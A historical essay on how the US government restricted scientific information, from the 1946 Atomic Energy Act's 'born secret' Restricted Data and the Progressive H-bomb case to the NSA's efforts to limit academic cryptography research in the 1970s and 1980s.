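Garisto quotes McMahon's first bill as supporting "the dissemination of scientific and technical information relating to atomic energy". That phrase survived all the redrafting and appears in the final text, US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), where Congress declared that such dissemination "should be permitted and encouraged". But it now comes second in a list of principles, in a section headed "Control of Information", and those principles apply only so far as they are consistent with a policy of controlling Restricted Data for the sake of defence and security.

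Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data" on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or its use to produce power, except what the AEC decided it could safely publish. Fissionable materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, can release energy in a chain reaction. May and Johnson had proposed that the commission mark its documents secret, much as the Army and Navy did. Under the final Act, information that met the definition was restricted without being marked, and the AEC could only release it. Wellerstein calls this the last of several awkward attempts to let the AEC enforce secrecy without making information inherently secret, and he thinks it failed. The Act's drafters were not thinking about discoveries by private citizens, since they had given the government a monopoly over most of the technology.

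To convict someone of disclosing Restricted Data, the government had to show that the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the disclosure would do so. A death sentence required intent to injure and a jury's recommendation, and only the attorney general could order a prosecution. Still, a physicist who wanted to publish on reactors had to guess whether a prosecutor would later decide he had "reason to believe" his work might help a foreign government. Most physicists would ask the AEC first or leave the subject alone.

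### Who won

The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission, and counts looser restrictions on sharing knowledge among their gains. That is partly true compared with wartime, but some of the loosening began under Groves. In November 1945, realising that Congress would be slow, he asked leading project scientists to write rules for releasing wartime research. His Declassification Office was fully at work by March 1946, and the AEC took over its procedures that November.

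The outcome looks worse than the May–Johnson bill. According to a history of classification on the website of FAS, the federation that the scientists founded, Congress continued the "comprehensive, rigid controls" of the wartime project. Wellerstein calls the legal design of the final secrecy provisions "much worse" than that of the provisions the scientists had defeated. But May–Johnson would have given the commission almost unlimited discretion, which officers might have used harshly, so nobody can say that physicists would have had an easier time under it.

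Civilians won control of the agency. Officers could not serve as commissioners, since the Act barred commissioners from any other employment. But an officer had to head the AEC's weapons division, and the AEC had to consult the Military Liaison Committee on every matter the committee considered militarily important, including the control of information about weapons. If the committee objected to a decision, the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy could take the dispute to the president. Groves had lost the institution he wanted to keep, but the secrecy he had argued for became stricter and came under civilian control.

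### The cut-off of Britain and Canada

The Act also closed the American programme to the countries that had helped to build it. The AEC could not exchange information on industrial uses with any other nation until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards against atomic weapons existed. The criminal clauses on Restricted Data covered help to "any foreign nation", with no exception for allies.

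In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, to go on working together after the war. According to the encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the American copy was lost among Roosevelt's papers after his death, and the British puzzled American officials when they mentioned the agreement. This private agreement would not have bound the AEC even if senators had known of it, because the Act made room only for treaties that the Senate had approved and agreements that Congress approved later. A reader commenting beneath Wellerstein's post claims, without giving a source, that McMahon did not know of Britain's role and later said he would have drafted the Act differently, and that the Act helped push Britain towards its own bomb. Britain tested a bomb in 1952.

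Congress had at least set a test for ending the restriction, which Breit's committee had not done in 1940. The test depended on an agreement with Moscow, so Stalin had some control over when Americans could again talk freely to British colleagues. In March 1946 a panel under David Lilienthal, who later became the first chairman of the AEC, had proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and inspect the plants that used it. This would have guarded against the bomb by controlling materials, with little need to control what physicists knew. By September Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator, was telling Truman that international control was not in sight.

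### The Philadelphia Story

In the autumn of 1945 nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, five faculty members and four graduate students, set out to prove that there was no secret to keep. During the war they had worked on radar, not the bomb, so they had made no promise of silence. William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics, organised seminars in which each of them worked out some part of atomic energy from published sources, chiefly pre-war papers and the government's own Smyth Report. None was an expert on his or her topic, because the aim was to show what non-experts could do. In early 1946 they compiled their notes into a book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*. Their department chairman wrote in the introduction that it contained nothing a physicist of any nation could not have worked out for himself.

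According to Wellerstein, the publisher, McGraw-Hill, showed the manuscript to two outside critics, who warned that the War Department would probably consider parts of it classified. The authors called a press conference to denounce censorship, then agreed to send the book to the War Department, hoping it would confirm that summaries of published work were legal. This worked against them, because officials reasoned that they could now recommend cuts since the authors had asked for an opinion. That reasoning implied that the authors could have published without asking and gone unpunished.

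The trouble was chapter 11, on the physics of a bomb. The Smyth Report had described the simplest way to set one off, which was to fire one piece of uranium at another. Park Miller, who had given that seminar, also described squeezing a core from all sides until it became dense enough to explode. This was, in simple form, the design of the Nagasaki bomb, though the authors did not know it. Officials treated even the method's name, "implosion", as taboo.

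Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, advised the War Department to say that the book did not involve project work and to make no further comment. He saw that the censors could ask the physicists to remove everything on assembling a bomb, but that a more precise request would reveal which of their guesses were correct. Officials rejected his advice. In July William Hutchinson, the head of the Declassification Office, went to Philadelphia and accused the physicists of having seen secret reports. He asked how else they could know the rate at which the Army produced plutonium, or the word "implosion". Stephens answered that the rate came from a remark by Niels Bohr in the *New York Times* and that the word was in the dictionary.

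Stephens and Miller offered to rewrite the section, which satisfied Hutchinson, but Groves wanted it removed. Hutchinson told the authors that they would get a letter of clearance if they cut it, and that the War Department would write to their publisher to object if they refused. This put official pressure on people whom the officials had no clear power to stop, as the North Carolina dental board's letters to whitening kiosks did. The authors gave way and asked in return for a letter from Groves stating that they were under no suspicion. He declined, saying that he did not know enough about the matter and had not "made or circulated any imputations".

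Soviet spies had already been at Los Alamos, so the cut probably kept little from Moscow that it could not get elsewhere. The censors did not know about the spies in July 1946. An army codebreaker first found signs of the breach that December, and his superiors told very few people. The censors could also reasonably worry about countries that had no spies in the project. At least one officer had a further complaint. In January 1947 William Parsons, who had armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight, heard about the book over drinks with some of the university's younger physicists. He suspected them of fishing for hints among former Los Alamos staff, which he called an unfair form of spying, and he was annoyed that they saw the wartime project's embarrassment as a triumph. In Bostrom's terms, he was worried about both a real information hazard and an embarrassment hazard.

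By then the Act had changed the authors' position. Parsons read the old draft of chapter 11, not knowing that they had agreed to cut it, and warned that the new AEC commissioners might themselves be liable if the chapter was published. If the passage was Restricted Data, the AEC also had to round up every copy. The authors had sent out 30 or 40, and the publisher had apparently lost the list of recipients. An FBI agent suggested that Stephens list them from memory. Stephens first asked what would happen to the people he named, some of whom might never have read the manuscript, and exactly what the AEC objected to. He received no full reply until February 1948, when an AEC official refused to approve the book, saying it departed from the 1946 understanding in several respects, which he did not list.

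The book came out later that year. Chapter 11 ended abruptly before it reached bomb design, and the material that had seemed fresh in 1945 was out of date. The book apparently attracted no reviews. In late 1948, officials at an AEC security clearance hearing held it against Robert Vought, who had co-written it as a graduate student. Stephens had to testify that the whole affair had been a tempest in a teapot.

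## Secrecy by default: nuclear information after 1946

The Philadelphia physicists had never held a secret document, yet an FBI agent wanted their help tracking down copies of their own manuscript. Officials could ask for this because of how Congress had defined Restricted Data.

The Act is usually read to mean that information meeting its definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, because such information needed no secrecy stamp. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, calls this information "born classified", and others call it "born secret". Congress used neither phrase, and the Act does not say outright that Restricted Data is classified, though it provides for declassifying it.

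Suppose a chemist with no clearance and no government contract works out a cheaper way to enrich uranium. The definition covers all data on producing fissionable material, so her method is Restricted Data. She may break the law by describing it to a colleague, although working it out was legal. Quist adds that someone in her position might not even be allowed to keep what she had created. Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, writes that scientists in other countries could in principle break the rule too. Harris also points out that knowledge of what was useful for weapons was itself restricted, so an outsider could break the rule without being able to know it.

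One argument for making secrecy the default was that a new discovery could be dangerous at once, so restricting it only after an official noticed it might be too late. Congress also doubted that anyone could separate knowledge about weapons from knowledge about power and basic science. But the default puts the burden on whoever wants to publish, and an official can keep something secret by doing nothing.

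### How information leaves the category

In late 1945 scientists led by Richard Tolman, advising General Groves on the release of wartime research, concluded that disclosure was in the nation's interest in the long run, by which they meant years rather than decades. Reviewers then compared each document with a guide to the topics that officials had cleared for release. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could release only what it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Quist calls this a severe test, and almost any fact about a reactor might fail it by helping an adversary a little.

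Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, when American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share peaceful technology with friendly countries. Officials could now release information if publication would not create "undue risk", which let them accept a small risk. Congress also told the AEC to keep its secrets under continuous review. From 1955 companies could apply for permits to see Restricted Data they needed for civilian work. But the definition of Restricted Data hardly changed, except that it now explicitly mentioned weapon design, and information was still born secret.

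The government rarely had to enforce the rule against outsiders. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, and they did. Both requests concerned real paths to a weapon, but the second also kept private companies out of a business that the government controlled.

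Since 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy has been able to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The secretary first did so in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers. Outsiders now have a named official who is responsible for the decision, which the 1946 Act did not give them.

### The memorandum of April 1947

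In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a presidential panel, reported that the AEC had kept some research secret for reasons other than national security. Doctors on the Army's bomb project had injected patients with plutonium to study how the body handles it. In December 1946 the project's former deputy medical director recommended releasing a report on two of these patients, which he thought would reveal nothing beyond what the declassification guide allowed.

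The new AEC overruled him. According to ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, a declassification officer wrote in February 1947 that the report's coldly scientific manner would have a very poor effect on the public. He thought the patients had probably consented, but he had no document to prove it, which left the government open to "a devastating lawsuit". On 17 April, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC turned this into a general instruction not to release any document that referred to experiments on humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", as quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). He wanted such documents marked secret.

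Some of the researchers objected. Robert Stone, a doctor in San Francisco, asked the AEC to declassify his work so he could publish it. According to the Spokesman-Review, Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, replied that all reports on human experiments would stay classified unless the experimenter was the subject. Wilson was sure that Stone appreciated "the questions of medical ethics and legal rights that are involved". In July an officer at Argonne National Laboratory reported that its biology and health directors thought that releasing the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused, on the ground that the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

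That year Carroll Wilson also required future experiments to offer some hope of helping the patient and to have evidence of consent. These were good rules, but the AEC also used them to decide which old reports it could release. None of the seventeen plutonium injections carried out before the rules had met them, so those reports stayed secret. Doctors elsewhere relied on the data for plutonium safety procedures, yet the full report did not become public until 1971.

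Insurance and public relations staff also reviewed medical papers before release, at least until April 1949. In February 1948 the insurance branch considered whether a report on the effects of radiation and metals might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees (quoted by ACHRE). In the end it did not predict that publication would unjustifiably harm the AEC's interests. But the readers it worried about were people who might have been injured at work, and in Bostrom's terms the hazard was to the AEC.

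This is unusually direct evidence of purpose, since the officials wrote down their reason at the time. However, ACHRE thought some officials may have believed that hostile public opinion would endanger national security, because it could stop programmes they considered essential. An official who believed that would have seen no conflict between protecting the AEC and protecting the country. That does not excuse what the AEC told outsiders. ACHRE found that the AEC publicly claimed to limit secrecy in science to matters of national security while privately applying these other tests.

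### Collecting bones to measure fallout

In the 1950s the AEC studied how much strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, was getting into people's bones. The scientists particularly wanted bones from babies and young children, but the Houston Press explained that they could not openly ask for them because the study, Project Sunshine, was classified. Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, quotes a planning transcript in which the AEC's Willard Libby suggested stillborn babies as a practical source. In 1955 Libby told a meeting that anyone who knew how to do "a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country.

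The AEC collected human tissue samples under a cover story in 20 foreign countries and many American states, according to Deseret News' *Skulduggery used to collect human tissue for fallout tests*. A related study found 36 per cent more strontium-90 in a stillborn baby from Utah than the average for 55 stillborn babies in Chicago. One baby cannot show that Utah was more contaminated, but families near the Nevada test site would have wanted to know the result, and perhaps to ask for more measurements.

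Roebke notes that fallout debris from a hydrogen bomb test could reveal something about how the bomb was made. A measurement of strontium in bone would presumably reveal much less. ACHRE found clear records that public relations was an express reason for keeping the tissue sampling secret, but had more trouble finding a national security reason in documents from the time. In 1995, surviving participants also struggled to reconstruct one.

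Presidents tried to stop this kind of secrecy. Executive orders from 1951 limited classification stamps to national security, and in 1972 President Nixon signed an order against using secrecy to conceal errors or avoid embarrassment. But officials could still ask people to keep unclassified information from the press, and ACHRE reported that fear of bad publicity was still a reason for withholding details of the plutonium injections in the early 1970s. According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the panel judged that the physical harm from the radiation was probably smaller than the damage that the secrecy and later dishonesty did to individuals, communities and the government.

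### *United States v. The Progressive*

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little training in physics, set out in the late 1970s to learn how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no clearance or access to Restricted Data, but he read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, and interviewed weapons scientists. He reasoned that if he could find the secret, a foreign government could too, and that the people secrecy kept uninformed were American citizens. He said that if his information was not already public, it should be, "so that ordinary citizens may have informed opinions about nuclear weapons".

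On 27 February 1979 the managing editor of *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department had inherited the AEC's power over Restricted Data. The Philadelphia physicists had given officials a similar chance to intervene in 1946. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court stopped it.

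The government sued on 8 March and obtained a temporary order the next day. Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin set out the arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The government claimed that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. It also made the broader claim that facts already public could become subject to secrecy when somebody selected the right ones and put them together. Bethe, whose own article the AEC had censored in 1950, swore that sizeable parts of Morland's text should be Restricted Data and that he did not believe scientists outside the government programmes knew its concepts. The secretaries of state and defense warned that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread.

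The magazine's lawyers replied that Morland had used information that any diligent person could find, and that other nations had it or could get it. They argued that a court should not stop publication in peacetime based on conjecture. Erwin Knoll, the editor, added that publishing would benefit the country by showing that its safety did not depend on "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy".

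Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb needs a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He also argued that a fact an expert can deduce is not necessarily available to everyone, citing the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a magazine photograph. But a government trying to build a hydrogen bomb would employ experts, so the example also supported the magazine's case. Bethe's statement about what outside scientists knew was stronger evidence for Warren's view.

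Judge Warren then weighed the two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The second outcome would be far worse, but Warren never estimated how likely that outcome was. By that reasoning, the government would win almost any dispute about hydrogen bombs in which it could show some danger.

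Warren also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, and he noted that the government wanted to remove only those details, not the magazine's criticism. That counts against the idea that officials were suppressing an opponent. But Morland's criticism was that secrecy did not work, and without the details readers would have had to take his word for it.

The Federation of American Scientists, whose founders had fought the secrecy provisions of the May–Johnson bill, told the court that the article could damage press freedom and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and urged an out-of-court settlement. Warren offered a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge as chair, all with security clearance. The offer failed, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first of its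 kind in the country.

The government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Roebke says Morland discovered that officials had already declassified the secret by mistake. Roebke also wrongly names the AEC, which Congress had abolished by then, as the plaintiff. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine ran the article as its cover story that November. The appeal judges never ruled on whether the born secret reading was compatible with the First Amendment. According to Quist, this remained the only case the government had brought over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. The reading has therefore been effective largely because people like the editors of *Scientific American* did as they were asked.

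The lawsuit also confirmed that Morland was broadly right. Warren wrote in his published findings that public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the American one. Norris Bradbury had warned the War Department about this kind of confirmation in 1946, when he advised it to say nothing precise about the Philadelphia book.

### What secrecy may have delayed

Defenders of nuclear secrecy can argue that delay is valuable even if a fact of physics cannot be hidden for ever. Warren granted that other countries might eventually get the hydrogen bomb, but argued that a delay could matter, and gave the example of Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to change the course of the war. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, some twenty-six years after the first American test. Secrecy could explain this, but so could the industrial difficulty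 of making the bomb, which Warren himself called the main obstacle in the same opinion. Quist likewise credits the silence about graphite with turning Germany away from it, a claim that Park and colleagues have since weakened.

The defence of secrecy is stronger for engineering than for physics, because a rival who knows that something is possible may still need years to make it work. Enrichment is probably the best example. It produces bomb material, so a cheap method could help many countries at once, which partly supports the requests of the 1960s and the decision of 2001. ACHRE had good reason to be harsh, but it accepted that some secrecy was merited in many cases. It also found that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people.

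The Department of Energy has published a list of all its declassification decisions since 1946, which at least shows outsiders what they may discuss. The department also argues that openness has security benefits, because international inspectors need access to nuclear sites and that access builds trust between countries.

Wellerstein is more sceptical, judging by reviews of his book. According to Harris, he argues that nuclear knowledge is especially hard to keep secret because anyone with the right training can work it out from physics, and that attempts to hide it often draw attention to it. Wellerstein wrote the book without a security clearance and says he does not want one. The historian Benjamin Wilson says Wellerstein portrays the system as messy, inconsistent and often self-defeating. In the early Cold War, officials tried to separate dangerous knowledge about weapons from safe knowledge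 about peaceful uses, but the two kept overlapping. Wellerstein also thinks the system was not inevitable. Oppenheimer, for instance, had wanted to control nuclear materials more than documents.

He also has reservations about exposure as a remedy. Hazel O'Leary, who became secretary of energy in 1993, oversaw the release of more information than the department and its predecessors had declassified in all the years before. The release included information about the plutonium experiments and the fact that the government had never announced about a fifth of its nuclear tests. Officials soon reversed much of this openness, citing the danger that more countries would get the bomb. Wellerstein finds it striking that "so little has changed" since the end of the Cold War. Morland and his editor had hoped that publishing the secret would help citizens challenge the nuclear establishment. Wilson takes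 the book to mean that reform may have to begin by exposing secrets, but that knowing them gives outsiders little power to change the institutions that kept them.

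## Legal warnings and voluntary review before publication: cryptography, 1975–1985

The judge who stopped *The Progressive* could rely on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress had passed no comparable law for cryptography, although some officials wanted a version of the "born secret" rule for codes. When university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods in the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign governments' messages and protects American ones, had no ready way to stop them. Over the next few years, people at the agency turned to export law, patent law, research funding and finally persuasion.

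### How public-key cryptography ended a near-monopoly

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of digits, can read it. Until the 1970s the sender and receiver had to share the same secret key, so somebody had to deliver it safely before they could communicate. Governments could afford the couriers and vaults this required. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of classified lectures for NSA newcomers, Boak (1981) remarked that making and delivering keys kept one of the agency's offices in business.

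In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described a way to avoid the delivery problem. Each person would have two matching keys, publish one and keep the other private. Anyone could encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key could decrypt it. Two people who had never met could therefore exchange secrets.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method of public-key encryption, known as RSA after their initials. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. In a small example, a woman chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send her the number 4, a friend cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder,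 31. She raises 31 to the power of 7, her private key, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper could work out the 7 only by splitting 33 into its primes. That is easy with 33, but nobody knew a quick way to do it when the primes had a hundred digits each.

Boak wrote that the NSA had enjoyed a "near-monopoly" on cryptography in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970. Companies then began building encryption devices for businesses, and computer fraud gave banks a reason to want them. Public-key cryptography made the change harder to reverse, because it put the most advanced ideas in the open literature and removed the need for much of the courier system that only governments could run.

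The NSA already knew about public-key cryptography. According to Boak, a British colleague had thought of it five years earlier, and both agencies had studied it in secret ever since. But in 1981 Boak was still not prepared to call it "a wave of the future". He listed drawbacks such as very long keys and the risk that an impostor would supply a false one, and he doubted that factoring would stay hard. These worries were reasonable, but the NSA saw much less use for the idea than the outsiders did, and nobody else could correct the two agencies while they kept it secret.

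### Joseph Meyer's letter to the IEEE

In July 1977 an officer of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member, J. A. Meyer. Meyer wrote that IEEE groups had been "publishing and exporting" articles on encryption, which federal arms-trade rules covered, and suggested that the institute and its authors could face prosecution. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in *Stanford* magazine, reports that Meyer did not name Hellman but listed the journal issues that contained his articles. Meyer ended by warning that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect". He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

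Hellman had already asked NSA staff which areas of research to avoid, and they would not tell him. They may have feared, as Norris Bradbury had in 1946, that a precise answer would itself reveal something secret. But a researcher who does not know which areas to avoid can be sure of avoiding them only by abandoning the whole subject.

Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. Hellman granted that government control of codes had been very useful in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too, so weak commercial codes also threatened national security. Schwartz concluded that Hellman and his students could legally publish. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the executive order on classified information seemed to cover unclassified work on codes. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 was less clear, because a public talk could count as an export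 if the act were read broadly, but it was doubtful that such a prosecution would survive a First Amendment challenge. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him, but "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you".

Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University on 10 October, three days after Schwartz gave his opinion. Schwartz advised them not to speak, because they were not Stanford employees, which would make it harder for the university to justify paying their legal bills, and because a long court case would hurt a new PhD more than a tenured professor. The students at first wanted to go ahead, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks. No one was prosecuted, and Meyer's letter had not kept any of the results secret.

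The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), a summary of a classified study, found that Meyer, an NSA employee, had written the letter solely on his own initiative, as an IEEE member, and that no NSA official had prompted him. This contradicted the suspicion that the agency had sent the letter through him so that it could deny involvement. The summary also reported no direct or indirect government harassment of scientists. Bobby Inman, a navy admiral who became director of the NSA around the time Meyer wrote, cited the finding about the letter when he denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work.

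The NSA's declassified internal history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), mostly supports the Senate's account of the letter. Johnson wrote for readers with security clearances, so he had little reason to protect the agency's public image, and he too says that Meyer "took matters into his own hands". But he adds that the NSA was hunting "diligently" for a way to keep cryptography from going public. Meyer had been promoting the export-law argument inside the agency, where it was one of several ideas under discussion. On this evidence, the NSA did not order the threat, but Meyer made public an option the agency was considering.

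The senators also wrote that the federal rules on cryptography were so vague that they created an uncertainty "not conducive to creative scholarly work". This was a problem regardless of anyone's intentions. A private individual could frighten a professional society because nobody, including the society's lawyers, could say exactly what the law forbade.

### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government much clearer power over inventors who applied for patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order, which he, unlike Szilard, had not asked for. If he revealed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents, he could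 face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the Patent Office did not explain the order, say how long it would last or tell Davida how he could appeal.

Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle also received an order, for an inexpensive voice scrambler that they planned to sell. *NSA Comes Out of the Closet*, an internal NSA article from 1996, describes a disagreement among the officials who reviewed Nicolai's application in April 1978. The agency released the article in 2021 with the author's name still classified (*Security quote of the week*, 2021). Neither the research staff nor the people who protected American communications wanted to classify the device. One senior official, Howard Rosenblum, pointed out that it used well-known, openly published techniques and that it was too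 late to keep them secret. The operations staff, who intercepted foreign messages, thought it could be dangerous. Inman sided with them and chose, in his words, to "err on the side of national security".

A cheap scrambler would make work harder for the same officials who wanted secrecy. They may still have been right, since they also knew best what foreign governments might buy. But Inman settled the doubt in a way that put the burden on Nicolai, who had no say and could not see the argument.

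Both inventors protested, and the press reported their cases widely. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. Three years later, Boak told his NSA audience that officials on both the code-making and the interception side were "quite capable of asserting irreparable harm where little or none exists". His example was the agency's past insistence on secret patents for trivial devices, which he did not name.

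### Who should pay for the research

University cryptographers depended heavily on government grants, especially from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds basic research. In 1975 one grant holder asked whether the NSA had sole legal authority to fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for this. In the spring of 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF to discuss coordination, and the NSF agreed to send the NSA relevant proposals for review. The NSF kept the final decision and would not accept unexplained recommendations against funding.

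The senators concluded that the NSA had not pressed the NSF to refuse grants, although some NSA officials had raised concerns about particular proposals. Corrigan-Gibbs is less charitable, drawing on another NSA internal history. The agency had reviewed and approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA, and according to that history his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". This complaint implies that the NSA was not reviewing proposals only for technical merit.

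In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men ask the NSA for money instead. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptographic research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. Observers disagreed about how much this was a power struggle between the two agencies. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund the field.

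The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December, with a new requirement that he show it any results that might need classification before publishing them and wait up to sixty days for a decision. MIT objected when the NSF proposed the same terms for Rivest. The university considered them unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter, on terms that both sides accepted.

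The government provided nearly all the money for serious unclassified research in the field, and Boak called this funding a "wedge" that nobody had yet driven with any force. He thought it was blunt because the officials who awarded grants mostly came from universities and believed in academic freedom. The NSF's independence therefore protected researchers better than any rule about cryptography. Inman had more success at the Office of Naval Research, which had helped to fund RSA. Johnson writes that Inman went to its director to secure a promise that the office would coordinate future grants of this kind with the NSA.

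### Bobby Inman's public appeal

In his first months as director, Inman asked a committee of senior NSA staff for options. They offered three: do nothing, seek a new law, or try to win voluntary cooperation. Those who favoured doing nothing worried that the attention from any public discussion might prompt foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, to buy better code machines. Bostrom counts such attention as a hazard in its own right.

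Inman first tried to get a law passed. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a US Cryptologic Board, which could restrict sensitive information and imprison offenders, in both cases for up to five years. Corrigan-Gibbs compares it to the Atomic Energy Act, though the draft had a time limit, which Restricted Data has never had. The bill did not advance. President Carter's administration wanted to loosen military control over commerce, and had just moved the protection of information unrelated to national security to the Commerce Department. Boak called the agency's attempts to compare cryptology with nuclear weapons research "half-hearted" and thought they failed because the public did not see a comparable danger.

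Inman then went to Berkeley to meet hostile faculty members. He recalled that for an hour they had "a dialogue of the deaf". Then the vice-chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues to suppose that the admiral was telling the truth and say how they would deal with the problem. According to Johnson, the atmosphere changed at once and they began to discuss compromises.

In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He said that uncontrolled publication of cryptologic information posed "serious dangers to our broad national interests". He could not describe particular codebreaking successes, but observed that the NSA would hardly stay in the business without some. He anticipated the charge of institutional self-interest by insisting that the concerns were every citizen's, not just one agency's. He accepted that the government might have to let technology circulate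 freely and act only in the hardest cases.

His case was stronger than his critics often acknowledged. He mainly feared that countries less skilled than the Soviet Union might learn to protect their messages by reading American papers. Boak thought it less likely, but possible, that academics would publish a method of attack that worked against American codes. Wallerstein adds that code machines stay in service for decades, and that in 1982 the United States was still using some designed soon after the Second World War. New theory could shorten their useful life.

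The case for publication also rested on security. By the early 1970s the NSA had evidence that the Soviet embassy in Washington was intercepting telephone calls carried by microwave, including those of defence contractors. Better commercial encryption would protect such calls. The agency's two jobs conflicted, since it wanted foreigners to use weak codes and Americans to use strong ones, and both could use a published method. The public's interest is harder to separate from the agency's here than in most disputes about incumbents, because the NSA's ability to read foreign messages both helped protect the country and made the agency important. Evidence that Inman was protecting the NSA's position is therefore weak evidence that he was not protecting the public.

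### Voluntary review and George Davida's dissent

Inman and the NSF's director asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to act as a neutral mediator. In 1980 it formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members were mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered and rejected a compulsory scheme in which authors would submit every paper in the field to the NSA. It did so partly because none of its members had sought clearance to see the evidence, so they could not judge the need for secrecy, and partly because researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

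They recommended a trial period in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to journals. The agency would return the manuscripts promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. An author who lost the appeal would still be free to publish.

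Davida, the only member who had received a secrecy order, dissented. He thought it too hard to separate basic research from knowledge of actual systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. He also expected the NSA to cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He had some reason to worry about this, because his colleagues had accepted the need for restrictions only as a working hypothesis. Hellman voted for the plan. Johnson says that Inman had lobbied Hellman privately and that Hellman, like others, had come to believe the government had a legitimate interest in the matter.

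By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme, according to Wallerstein. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, gives a lower figure of 25 papers by 1982 and describes a study group of more than twenty people, so the two accounts may be counting differently. The National Research Council found that the NSA had requested only a few changes by 1996 and that the review seemed to have had no lasting chilling effect. Johnson describes one case in which the agency helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir, who thanked it.

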